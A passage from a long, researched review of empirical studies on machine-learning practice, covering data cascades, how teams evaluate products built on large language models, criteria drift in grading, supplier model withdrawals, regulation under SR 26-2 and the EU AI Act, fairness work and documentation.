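2. It trained a model on the records to predict where poachers would strike next. Testing the model on held-out records could not reveal the problem, because the same attacks would be missing from those too.
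3. The team deployed the model, and the people who patrolled the area said the predicted locations were wrong.
4. Only after working with the patrollers did the team learn how incomplete its data were.

The patrollers were already short of resources. If they had followed the predictions, they might have concentrated on a few areas and left others open to poachers. Talking to them before training could have revealed the gap with much less effort. Sambasivan and colleagues found that teams often consulted such experts only when a model was not working.

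They identified four types of cascade. Some practitioners reported more than one.

| Source of the cascade | Practitioners reporting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world | 29 of 53 (54.7%) | Slight movements of a traffic camera caused a model to miss violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 23 (43.4%) | The missing poaching attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 17 (32.1%) | Field staff left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
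| Poor documentation between organisations | 11 (20.8%) | Collaborators changed the format of medical robotics data, and the team lost four months of data collection |

Cascades from the physical world took longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. Teams had often trained their models on unusually clean data. Some models for detecting eye disease, for example, failed when images had small specks of dust on them.

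Conflicting rewards affected 8 of the 14 practitioners in Africa but only 2 of the 16 in the United States. The Americans could more often use existing data, so they probably depended less on busy field staff. These groups are too small for a reliable comparison between regions.

Good records prevented some of the damage. One team collecting data in Nordic waters kept notes so detailed that they included the time of a lunch break. That note later helped the team diagnose a problem and save much of the dataset.

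### What the figure of 92% counts

Sambasivan and colleagues report a prevalence of 92%, which means that 49 of the 53 practitioners described at least one cascade, according to their coding of the transcripts. It doesn't mean that 92% of projects had one.

The share of practitioners who have experienced a cascade can be much larger than the share of projects that have one. If each project independently had a 30% chance of a cascade, someone who had worked on seven projects would have a 1 − 0.7⁷ chance of having experienced at least one, which is also about 92%. The interviews don't give the number of projects without a cascade, so the rate per project can't be calculated from them.

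The definition also covers very different amounts of damage, from wasted time to harm to the people a system was supposed to help. Of the 53 practitioners, 24 had run into two or more serious data problems in a single project. The study is good evidence that such problems are common among practitioners in these fields, but it cannot show how often a typical company should expect one.

### Why model work gets the credit

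Most interviewees understood that data quality mattered, but they had incentives to neglect it. New models led to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track. Clients expected impressive results quickly and were reluctant to pay for careful data collection, so some practitioners tuned their models to do well in demonstrations. At university, the interviewees had mostly practised on small, clean datasets.

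Standard measurements reinforce this. A team that spends a month improving its model can show a higher test score, but Sambasivan and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of how well a dataset represents the world. If the team spent that month finding poaching attacks missing from its data, its score might even fall, because the new test would include cases the old one left out.

Nurses, farmers and patrollers often had to record data on top of their usual jobs for little or no extra money, which gave them reason to neglect it. One community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the data were good, and eventually lost motivation. In a few projects, field workers invented data when they were paid nothing or a fixed sum per task. Paying more did not always help, because high payments sometimes led people to collect too many cases of one kind. One Indian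 healthcare practitioner had more success by showing field staff the quality of their data as they entered it.

Sambasivan and colleagues recommend that employers count data work towards promotion and that conferences treat research on data as mainstream. These suggestions are reasonable given the interviews, but the study did not compare organisations that reward data work with those that don't.

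### What observers see and interviewees leave out

Passi's notes recorded the credit-score threshold in June 2017, while the team was still working with it. In November, a business analyst said the project had failed because there are thousands of reasons for bad credit, and most of them are not in the data. Passi and Barocas point out that he was describing the difficulty of the final task, not of the original aim. An interviewer who arrived in November could have recorded an accurate explanation of why credit scores are hard to predict without learning that dealers' decisions had once been the target.

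Observation also shows who takes part in a decision. *Studying technology use as social practice*, a discussion of ethnography in healthcare, notes that earlier workplace studies found many supposedly individual tasks to be collaborative. Cleaning the salary data was such a task. The data scientist might later have remembered doing it alone, or forgotten it because he ended up changing nothing.

But the company could decide what data the researchers could collect, and its legal and personnel departments vetted the research documents. Working as a data scientist gave Passi access to everyday technical discussions, but it also made business staff hesitant to criticise. Some offered polite remarks such as "your team did its best", and Passi had to remind them that this was a research interview.

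The observer also chooses what to include. The two accounts of the car-loan project emphasise different events, and only one mentions the deleted leads. Both come from the same person's fieldwork, so they do not independently confirm each other. Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company, but describe only this one in detail.

Sambasivan and colleagues conducted a much broader study, with interviews of about 75 minutes each. The pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work, so they relied on what practitioners remembered. This is a particular weakness when studying a chain of causes, because someone who knows that a project failed may recall an early data problem but forget similar problems in projects that succeeded.

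Observing several places is one way to combine the strengths of field observation and interviews. Engdahl's recent doctoral dissertation at Lund University, *Pixels and Weights*, studies several computer-vision research laboratories. It covers developing and using models, and building the benchmark datasets that researchers use to compare them. But research laboratories may be easier to enter than lenders or hospitals, and their staff are less likely to have a client waiting for the result.

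## Interviews with teams that build on large language models

Most practitioners in the earlier studies trained their own models. Many teams now build on a large language model, a program that another company has trained on vast amounts of text and that responds to written requests. They usually reach it through an API and steer it mainly with a prompt, the written instructions sent with each request. At the foundry, inspectors might write a short note about every rejected casting, and the manager might want a language model to summarize each note in one sentence for the next shift.

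### The phases of CRISP-ML(Q) when a supplier trains the model

| CRISP-ML(Q) phase | Shrinks | Grows | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and data understanding | Collecting training data | Agreeing on what a good answer is | Trying a prompt to see if the idea works |
| Data preparation | Labelling for training; shaping features | Preparing documents for the system to look up | Making test cases without a training set to draw on |
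| Modelling | Training | Comparing finished models | Writing prompts; choosing a supplier |
| Evaluation | Reliance on one accuracy score | Grading by people | Checking the language models that grade other models |
| Deployment | Running the model on the team's own hardware | Limits on what the system may do | Updating software while an agent is in the middle of a task |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Retraining | Reviewing live answers | Responding when the supplier changes or withdraws the model |

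Studer and colleagues advise a team to stop or pause a project in the first phase if it has too few training samples. The foundry needs no training samples for its summaries, so it can write a prompt and look at results the same afternoon. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, relays similar advice from a developers' guide, which recommends trying a single request to a model, with examples and relevant documents, before building anything more elaborate.

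Teams that build on large language models still need data for testing. A team with no training data has nothing to hold back as a test set, so it has to make one from scratch. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in pilot or full use. They define an agent as a system in which a language model carries out several steps with tools such as a database. Two of the interviewed teams needed months to collect and label test cases.

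Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model as supplied. Of the 53 survey respondents who described how they wrote prompts, 79% wrote them by hand, sometimes with a language model's help. The teams chose a model by trying the most powerful ones available and keeping whichever did best on their task. CRISP-ML(Q) recommends the opposite order, starting with a simple model and adding capacity gradually. The teams could start with powerful models because running one cost little compared with the doctors' or engineers' time it saved.

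Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs and 52% used another language model as a judge. Many teams restricted what an agent could do, for example by letting it read a system but not change it.

### When the supplier changes the model

The monitoring phase of CRISP-ML(Q) deals mainly with changes in the world around a fixed model. A supplier can also change its model while the foundry's notes stay the same. Studer and colleagues recommend being able to return to a previous version, but customers can't return to a model that the supplier has switched off.

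*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined how programmers responded to such withdrawals, using 5,139 code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from a withdrawn model came after the shutdown date. A late move doesn't show that an application had already started to fail, although the paper's abstract treats the two as equivalent. Among the late changes that two people checked by hand, 40% repaired a live product, while 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault. Some failures were hard to see. In one application, the error-handling code hid the problem, and the program identified every breed as "Golden Retriever".

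Longer notice seems to help people move on time. When Anthropic withdrew models with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the moves came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. But leaving the OpenAI service meant rewriting code instead of just changing a model's name, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

Products that relied only on prompts needed a median of six added lines of code to switch models. The 62 products with a fine-tuned model, which the team had trained further on its own examples, needed 693, because the extra training is lost with the old model. Teams in Pan and colleagues' study avoided fine-tuning partly for this reason. Only 4.5% of the messages accompanying the code changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check whether something that used to work still does. Some programmers may have tested without mentioning it, but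 there is little sign that most compared the new model's answers with the old one's.

### Why informal checks persist

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The interviewees were researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, in organisations of fewer than five people to more than 500. Their products included a system that writes up clinical conversations, voice assistants for cars and a tool for analysing legal documents.

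Seventeen of them collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject experts and 13 had tried automated tests. Twelve began with what practitioners call vibe checks, in which they tried the product and judged whether the answers seemed right. Only three used a language model as a judge.

Vibe checks can be systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the dialogue aloud, and entered marks in a large spreadsheet. Another interviewee used first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated many more answers under different settings for users to rate.

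The alternatives were often less informative. One interviewee called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. Another said that a thumbs-down from a lawyer doesn't show which of several possible errors the lawyer noticed. New evaluation software takes time to learn, and people may reasonably disagree about what a good answer is.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should help teams make the checks more systematic instead of trying to replace them. The interviews show that the checks are useful, but not how many faults they miss. In one team, nobody had noticed anything wrong with a chatbot's tone until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. The habit is also older than the boom that began in 2022. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhou and others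 in which 71% of people working on text generation trusted manual inspection over automated measures. The habit may therefore come more from working with open-ended text in general than from anything specific to large language models.

### Scores that do not point to a repair

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had results they did not know how to use. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. One interviewee described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing why. The chatbot team knew it had to address the patronising tone, but the remedy might have been a different prompt, shorter answers or a new order of questions.

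Suppose the foundry builds a tool that answers questions by finding the right entry in the maintenance log and giving it to a language model, and the tool answers half of the test questions correctly. The errors could come entirely from the search, entirely from the model's use of the entry, or from both, since two independent steps that each work 71% of the time would together work about 50% of the time. To find out, the team can give the model the right entry for every test question. If the score rises to 95%, the search was the main problem. If it stays at 50%, the team should look at the prompt or the model. Real products have more parts, and one interviewee described having to develop a separate set of tests to find the cause.

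Another team chose to measure groundedness, which is whether the documents supplied to the system support its answer, because its members objected to that measure least. When an interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product, nobody answered. Better diagnosis would not have helped, because the team had never decided what score was acceptable. The minimum criterion in CRISP-ML(Q) is meant to prevent this omission.

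Van der Maden and colleagues present the gap as a new finding. They say that in older machine learning, a low score pointed to the component at fault. This overstates the difference from language models, because entanglement caused a similar difficulty in older systems. But a team with its own model can at least retrain it on better data, while a team using a supplier's model often can't.

They recommend writing down each component's most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could adjust. They also advise changing one thing at a time, which makes causes easier to identify but can miss two changes that help only in combination.

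### Rules that change during grading

Deciding on a standard in advance is hard. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that proposes grading criteria and writes automatic checks for them. The practitioners were asked to judge how well a language model had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. They marked outputs good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that best matched their marks.

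Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Several participants changed earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with previous grades, without believing that it was bad.

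The foundry's summaries show how such a change affects earlier grades. An inspector starts with the rule that a good summary states the defect and its cause. Seven of the first ten summaries pass. The tenth gives wet sand as the cause, but the inspector notices that the original note doesn't mention a cause and the model has invented one. The inspector changes the rule so that a summary should state the cause if the note gives one and otherwise leave it out.

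| Note and summary | Number | First rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note gives a cause and the summary states it | 4 | Good | Good |
| The note gives no cause but the summary invents one | 3 | Good | Bad |
| The note gives no cause and the summary leaves it out | 2 | Bad | Good |
| The note gives a cause but the summary omits it | 1 | Bad | Bad |

The score falls only from seven to six out of ten, but five of the grades have changed. An automatic check that passes every summary containing a cause matched all ten original grades but matches only five of the new ones, no better than chance. The team has to regrade the old summaries before using them to compare prompts or choose a check. It will probably also rewrite the prompt, and the new summaries may have faults that neither rule covers.

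The inspector's new rule is an improvement because it would make sense to someone who had never seen the model's output. Accepting "most" instead of "all" is more doubtful, because the participants may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. A team can guard against this by writing down the reason for each change and having someone else review it. It can also set the rule using one batch of outputs and then apply it to a new batch, which gives some of the protection that a held-out test set provides in CRISP-ML(Q).

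Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine the criteria for judging outputs until they have judged some, and they doubt that more time would settle the criteria. A study of nine people, each working for up to 40 minutes, can't support such a broad conclusion. It is plausible, though, that people revise their criteria as they judge outputs, and the researchers note that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read students' work.

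Later researchers have mostly accepted criteria drift and built on it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool that derives its rules from outputs, and criticizes many other tools for still requiring users to state their criteria at the start. *RubricCraft* (2026) names EvalGen as its closest precedent and looks for criteria where solutions to a task differ.

Other studies suggest that a language model used as a judge may not follow a revised rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for medical conversations while keeping the answers the same, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% flipped in pairs with the model Gemma, and 32.2% in pairs with the model LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked them by hand. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewording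 the disputed parts of a marking scheme without using human grades made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. So if the foundry uses a model to grade its summaries, it has to compare the model's verdicts with the inspector's new grades as well as change the written rule.

### The workflow of teams that build coding agents

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. All 20 worked on software engineering agents, such as those that write or repair code. The researchers derived a loop of seven stages: requirements, evaluation, data, system construction, testing and deployment, human feedback, and adaptive maintenance.

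Evaluation comes second, before construction, because teams need a way to tell whether each new version is better than the last. CRISP-ML(Q) also sets success criteria at the start, but these teams often built the tests early too. The data stage is conditional, since a team that relies on prompts may need no training data. During construction, teams start with an existing model and a prompt, and train the model further only if that fails. They also build a harness, the software around the model that controls its memory, tools and permissions. They store prompts alongside the code and track every version.

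Maintenance includes removing things, such as rules that a team added to make up for a weak model but that can hold back a stronger one. Lyu and colleagues describe the effect of supplier updates as "change nothing, change everything", a play on the slogan by Sculley and colleagues.

Evaluation was central to these teams' work but still unreliable. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees had no reliable way to tell whether an agent's work was good. Existing tests sometimes rejected a solution that was better than the one the test writers had in mind. The same agent could also get different scores on two runs. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two runs will typically differ by about six points, so a team could easily miss the benefit of a prompt change that adds three points.

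Lyu and colleagues then surveyed 80 other builders of such agents, and 91% agreed with the workflow. This is weaker support than it appears, because respondents rated statements the researchers had written. The survey shows that the workflow seemed reasonable to them, but not that they would have described the same stages themselves. Also, 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies.

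### A new process, or the old one with its effort moved?

Lyu and colleagues conclude that building agents reorganises the traditional development process without eliminating it. Most of their interviewees said that coding agents had sped up implementation, though experiments can test this better than interviews can. They still had to gather requirements, coordinate with other teams and deploy the result. One said that writing code had never been the slow part. Reviewing code took more effort than before, and some people had given up reading changes of 10,000 or 20,000 lines. On this view, the foundry's summary project still has an aim, data, a model, a test and a live system, and only the time spent on each has changed. CRISP-ML(Q) already mentions starting from a model trained on other data.

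The case for a new process is that a supplier may control the model and the team may be unable to settle its criteria at the start. CRISP-ML(Q) has no task for dealing with a supplier that changes or withdraws a model. It also calls for comparing results with criteria set in the first phase, but the inspector at the foundry discovered the most important criterion while reading the tenth summary. Work can also begin with a demonstration. One interviewee said that product managers now build one before writing any requirements because it costs so little.

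The phases of CRISP-ML(Q) still cover most of this work, so a team could keep them. It would need to add tasks for managing prompts and responding to the supplier, and to treat its first success criteria as a draft. Teams on older projects also revised their criteria, as in the bank's attempts to group its customers. The biggest change is that a team can now produce hundreds of outputs before it has agreed on how to judge them.

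### How quickly these findings age

Van der Maden and colleagues finished their interviews in May 2025 and presented them in April 2026. Half of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 named the models they used, among them Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. Kim's 2026 data list both models as withdrawn. The EvalGen study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in October 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the study with the same model.

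Figures about tools and habits will probably go out of date fastest. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and they warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates. Comparing studies is an unreliable way to measure change. Three of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 interviewees used language models as judges, compared with 52% of respondents in Pan and colleagues' survey a few months later, but the first group worked on many kinds of product and the second only on agents.

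Findings about how people form judgements should stay valid for longer, because they depend less on any particular model. The practitioners who graded tweets in 2024 refined their criteria by looking at outputs. Some of the practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a year later did the same, though they were working with newer models on quite different products.

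## Studies of governance and documentation in daily work

Teams that build on large language models mostly decide for themselves what to test and document. In banking, and for some AI systems sold in the European Union, regulators also set requirements. CRISP-ML(Q) does not cover legal constraints, so teams have to work out where these requirements fit among its phases.

### What the rules require

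For 15 years, American banks worked from a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and older kinds of machine learning but not generative AI or agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. According to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy CRA, the agencies plan to request information about both.

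The guidance centres on "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. They need technical knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for people to act on their findings. The depth of their review depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. In urgent cases they may use it earlier if they tell the people concerned about its limitations and restrict or closely monitor its use.

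The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and most of its detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as safety components in critical infrastructure. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify systems under the Act, gives non-interactive classifiers in non-sensitive fields as an example of low risk. The foundry's casting model would probably fall into that group, though the study describes the classification rules as far from straightforward to apply.

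The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

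The delay happened partly because technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially published for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first such standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, so teams preparing now have to work largely from the legal text.

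| Phase of CRISP-ML(Q) | US banking guidance (SR 26-2) | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Business and data understanding | A clear statement of purpose, with advice from the model's users | Risk management, which continues through later phases (Article 9) |
| Data preparation | Checks on the quality and relevance of the data | Data governance (Article 10) |
| Modelling | A record of design choices and assumptions | Technical documentation (Article 11); automatic logs (Article 12); human oversight (Article 14) |
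| Evaluation | Validation, usually before first use | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Deployment | Known limits on use; an entry in the bank's inventory of models | Instructions for use (Article 13) |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Comparison of the model's outputs with real outcomes | Monitoring of the product after its release (Article 72) |
| All phases | Policies and named responsibilities | A quality management system |

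ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, belongs in the last row. Certification shows that an organisation has processes for governing AI, but the standard doesn't specify what any particular product must do. The standard is also not one of the EU's harmonised standards, so a certified company can't presume that its high-risk systems comply with the Act.

Most of the duties in the table resemble tasks already in CRISP-ML(Q). The main difference is that someone outside the project can ask for proof that the team did them.

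### Applying the AI Act at a startup

Companies rarely let researchers watch them prepare for a new law. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos could study a startup from the inside because Jarvers was its AI governance officer. The company has about ten people in development and related roles, makes training and support software for industry, and already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its products are not high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare in case later products were.

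The researchers condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on them, the most time the managers were willing to pay for. Small groups wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and what it could add. Everyone then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort.

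The developers' reactions depended largely on whom they thought a requirement would help. Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically. The team already wanted such records because customers often described errors incompletely, so it installed one logging tool for both purposes. Another article requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. An audit found that the product's names, icons and introductory messages already did this, so the team only had to document it.

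The developers were much less positive about technical documentation, calling its value beyond compliance "negligible" and worrying about keeping it up to date. They placed formal risk management in the chart's "Money Pit" corner, for high effort and low impact, because they felt they already dealt with risks when they tested and reviewed code.

Unclear law caused some of the difficulty. The startup uses another company's model instead of training its own, so the team struggled to see what the article on data governance required of it. The Act also provides for a simplified documentation form for small companies, but the form still didn't exist 18 months after enactment.

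Some participants wrote afterwards that the law and good products overlapped more than they had expected. They were answering a colleague whose job was to make governance succeed, yet seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the work for eight weeks, too short to see whether anyone maintains the new documents. The chart also shows only what developers think is useful. A regulator, or a factory worker who relies on the software, might have scored technical documentation higher, but neither took part.

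Many practitioners know less about the Act than this team did. *TechOps* (2025) tested documentation templates and found that many participants, especially those without legal training, did not know what the Act required them to document. Some also needed help recording enough for governance without giving away intellectual property. In the survey for *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), 11 of 15 IT professionals were already working on projects that fall under the Act.

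### What product teams needed for fairness work

Researchers had studied a related kind of governance well before the AI Act. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. They left the meaning of fairness open, and told anyone who asked for a definition to think of cases where a system performs differently for different groups in ways people may consider undesirable.

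Academic work at the time concentrated on algorithms that correct a model's bias without changing the training data, but most of the interviewees looked to the data first. Among the 21% of survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% (about 41 of 56 people) had collected more training data.

Collecting the right data could be expensive and slow. An engineer working on automatic essay marking needed more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the training data. The team couldn't tell which new essays would score highly without paying people to mark them, so the engineer wanted advice on which schools to collect from. Another team often needed two weeks to find out whether more images had helped.

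Some teams changed the product instead. One image-captioning system often described female doctors as nurses. Its team replaced both words with "healthcare professional", which stopped the stereotyped mistake, but the system no longer distinguished doctors from nurses. Other teams blocked particular outputs and found that this harmed some groups of users.

Teams frequently learned about serious problems from customers or the press. Of the respondents asked, 49% said their team had found a possible fairness problem in its products, and most of the others suspected that some had gone undetected. Only 21% of all respondents said their team gave fairness high priority. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had received bad publicity, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most, and teams that had never been in the news may have done even less.

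### Missing demographic data and dropped features

A team can't compare a model's errors across groups without knowing who belongs to which group. Many teams in the study lacked this information. American school districts, for example, typically did not let companies collect it for individual pupils. One team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it.

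Guessing which group people belong to can make a real difference between groups look smaller, even if the errors are random. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20% of the people in group A and 10% of those in group B, the groups are the same size, and the tool that guesses membership puts one person in five in the wrong group. The people it labels as A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their measured rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18%. For those it labels as B, the rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12%. The measured gap is six percentage points instead of the true ten.

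The 2026 amendment to the AI Act addresses part of this problem. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis under EU privacy law for certain processing of data to detect bias. This may help a European company that has the relevant data but was unsure whether it could use them, though not one that never collected them.

Practitioners sometimes respond to fairness concerns by removing a sensitive feature. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. In one of them, from 2022, participants tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring a person's sex. This may not work, because a model can still get some of the same information from the person's occupation or first name, much as the foundry's model relied on temperature once it had lost its moisture sensor. If the team deletes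 the column instead of keeping it aside for testing, it also can't check whether men and women get different results.

### Who can hold up a release

Finding a problem has little effect if nobody has the authority to act on it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people who worked on fairness or other aspects of responsible AI. Their most common difficulties were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and incentives that did not match the work. Their companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure. Participants at a workshop on the early findings recommended, among other things, giving people at different levels of an organisation the power to veto a release.

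Ali and colleagues (2023) studied ethics workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. According to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's summary, these workers lack formal authority, so they have to rely on diplomacy and take on personal risk when they argue for governance. In Deng and colleagues' review, more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, and many describe resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

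Under the American banking guidance, expert reviewers are supposed to have the influence that these ethics workers lack. But neither the interviews nor the workshop tested whether a veto leads to better products. A person with a veto might use it rarely for fear of upsetting colleagues, or use it so often that teams stop bringing them difficult cases.

Reviews also limit how often a team can update its model. If each review takes two weeks, a team that waits for approval can release at most 26 versions a year, while a pipeline that retrains every night produces 365. In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that the frequency of validation may depend on how often and how much a model changes. A bank could therefore compromise by validating the pipeline once, agreeing on limits for each new version, and calling the reviewers back when a version falls outside them.

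Sometimes a company decides not to release a product. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU and publicly cited regulatory uncertainty. Meta may also have had commercial reasons.

### Simpler models and explanations of complex ones

Rules can influence the choice of model before anyone trains it, as ING's teams found with models that nobody could explain. The Federal Reserve and the other American agencies allow complex models, but they treat complexity as a source of risk and expect more rigorous testing when a model is highly complex. A bank that chooses a simpler model therefore doesn't have to test it as rigorously. To find out how much accuracy it gives up, the bank would have to build both models and compare them on the same cases.

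A simple model can make some mistakes easier to find. If the foundry's model were a short list of weights, a reviewer might see that the largest weight belonged to the repair code, which new castings don't have, and recognise the leakage.

The alternative is to keep the complex model and explain its outputs. Two common techniques, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. Under SR 26-2, such measures may be more practical than a theoretical review for some models. Deng and colleagues describe recent studies in which practitioners adapted these explanations to show the features that mattered most to their customers or colleagues.

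Explanations can also give false confidence. In a 2020 study that the review describes, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and found reasons to excuse a model's suspicious behaviour. The analysts at the subscription business made a similar mistake when they accepted a model because its list of features looked familiar. Asking for an explanation is therefore a weaker safeguard than asking someone with relevant knowledge to look for a prediction that the explanation can't justify.

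### Documents written after the work

According to the review, practitioners often did not document responsible-AI work before 2023. Heger and colleagues (2022), for example, found that practitioners documented their data piecemeal, with little connection to goals such as fairness. In more recent studies, companies have assigned documentation to particular people, and a few include it in staff performance targets. Earlier studies also found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in daily work, but practitioners have since started to adapt the checklists to their own projects.

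The change may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier and later studies mostly interviewed different people at different companies. One study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this was a change in attitudes rather than documentation. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), a few participants kept records specifically about fairness, while many said that their organisations did not document fairness requirements.

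Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have written studies of the kind they reviewed. Holstein is one of the nine, so the review is not an independent check on his earlier findings.

Teams that do write documents may write them late. At the startup, the first action for 4 of the 14 requirements was to document something the company already did, such as its security measures or how people could check the AI's output. This fits Parnas and Clements' advice to write the documents an ideal process would have produced. A late document can still help a new colleague or an auditor, but it can't change the decision it describes, and the writer may no longer remember which alternatives the team rejected.

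### Is it only paperwork?

Many practitioners complain that governance produces paperwork instead of better systems. The startup's developers saw almost no value in technical documentation, and an IT manager at ING guessed that people spent 70% of their time on it. In several studies that Deng and colleagues review, practitioners feared that their own work was turning into box-ticking because they lacked the time and staff to do it properly.

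Legal research by Edelman, cited in the review, found that after the United States passed laws against workplace discrimination, companies set up personnel procedures that could become detached from real reform. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of diligence even where practice had stayed the same. Waldman later observed this pattern in privacy compliance. Deng and colleagues call it "symbolic compliance" and think it may already be emerging in responsible AI. These earlier cases show that paperwork can replace reform, but not how often it does in machine-learning teams.

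Defenders of documentation reply that it forces people to state decisions they would otherwise leave vague. According to the review, Passi and Jackson's fieldwork showed that poor records of how a team had chosen its features and measures made the results ambiguous and hard to explain. In a 2023 study, practitioners said a Google guidebook on designing AI products had helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. At the startup, one engineer said that when a customer reported an error, the new logs let the team trace exactly what had happened.

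The evidence that documentation takes too much time and the evidence that it prevents mistakes both come mainly from what practitioners told researchers. None of these studies compared similar teams with and without a documentation duty. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments. More of the testimony is about the time documentation takes, but people notice the hours they spend on a form more easily than the mistakes it prevents.

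The two positions are also compatible, because some documents require a decision and others don't. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask organisations to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found, instead of relying on rigid templates. Suppose the foundry's form has a space for the model's accuracy. The model that passes every casting gets 98%, and a manager signs. If the form also had spaces for how many of the 20 defective castings the model missed and who accepted that number, the manager would have to sign for missing all 20.

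## Records left by pipelines and notebooks

Practitioners' own accounts are the main evidence on how long documents take to write and how often teams retrain a model or go back to the data. Software records some of this work as it happens. Researchers can use these records to study thousands of projects at once, but they have to infer from code and files what people were doing.

### Cutting a pipeline's records into models

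*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analyses the traces that 3,000 pipelines at Google left over four months. The pipelines trained over 450,000 models and belonged to hundreds of teams, working on products such as advertising and maps. Google's software had recorded every step that a pipeline ran, along with the data or models that each step took in and produced.

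These records are hard to count because they are linked. A pipeline that runs for months uses the same data for several models, and a single trace could contain almost 7,000 connected records. Xin and colleagues therefore cut each trace into "graphlets", one for each trained model. A graphlet contains one training run and:

1. every earlier step that the training run depended on
2. any checks that the pipeline made on the same data, even if the training did not use their results
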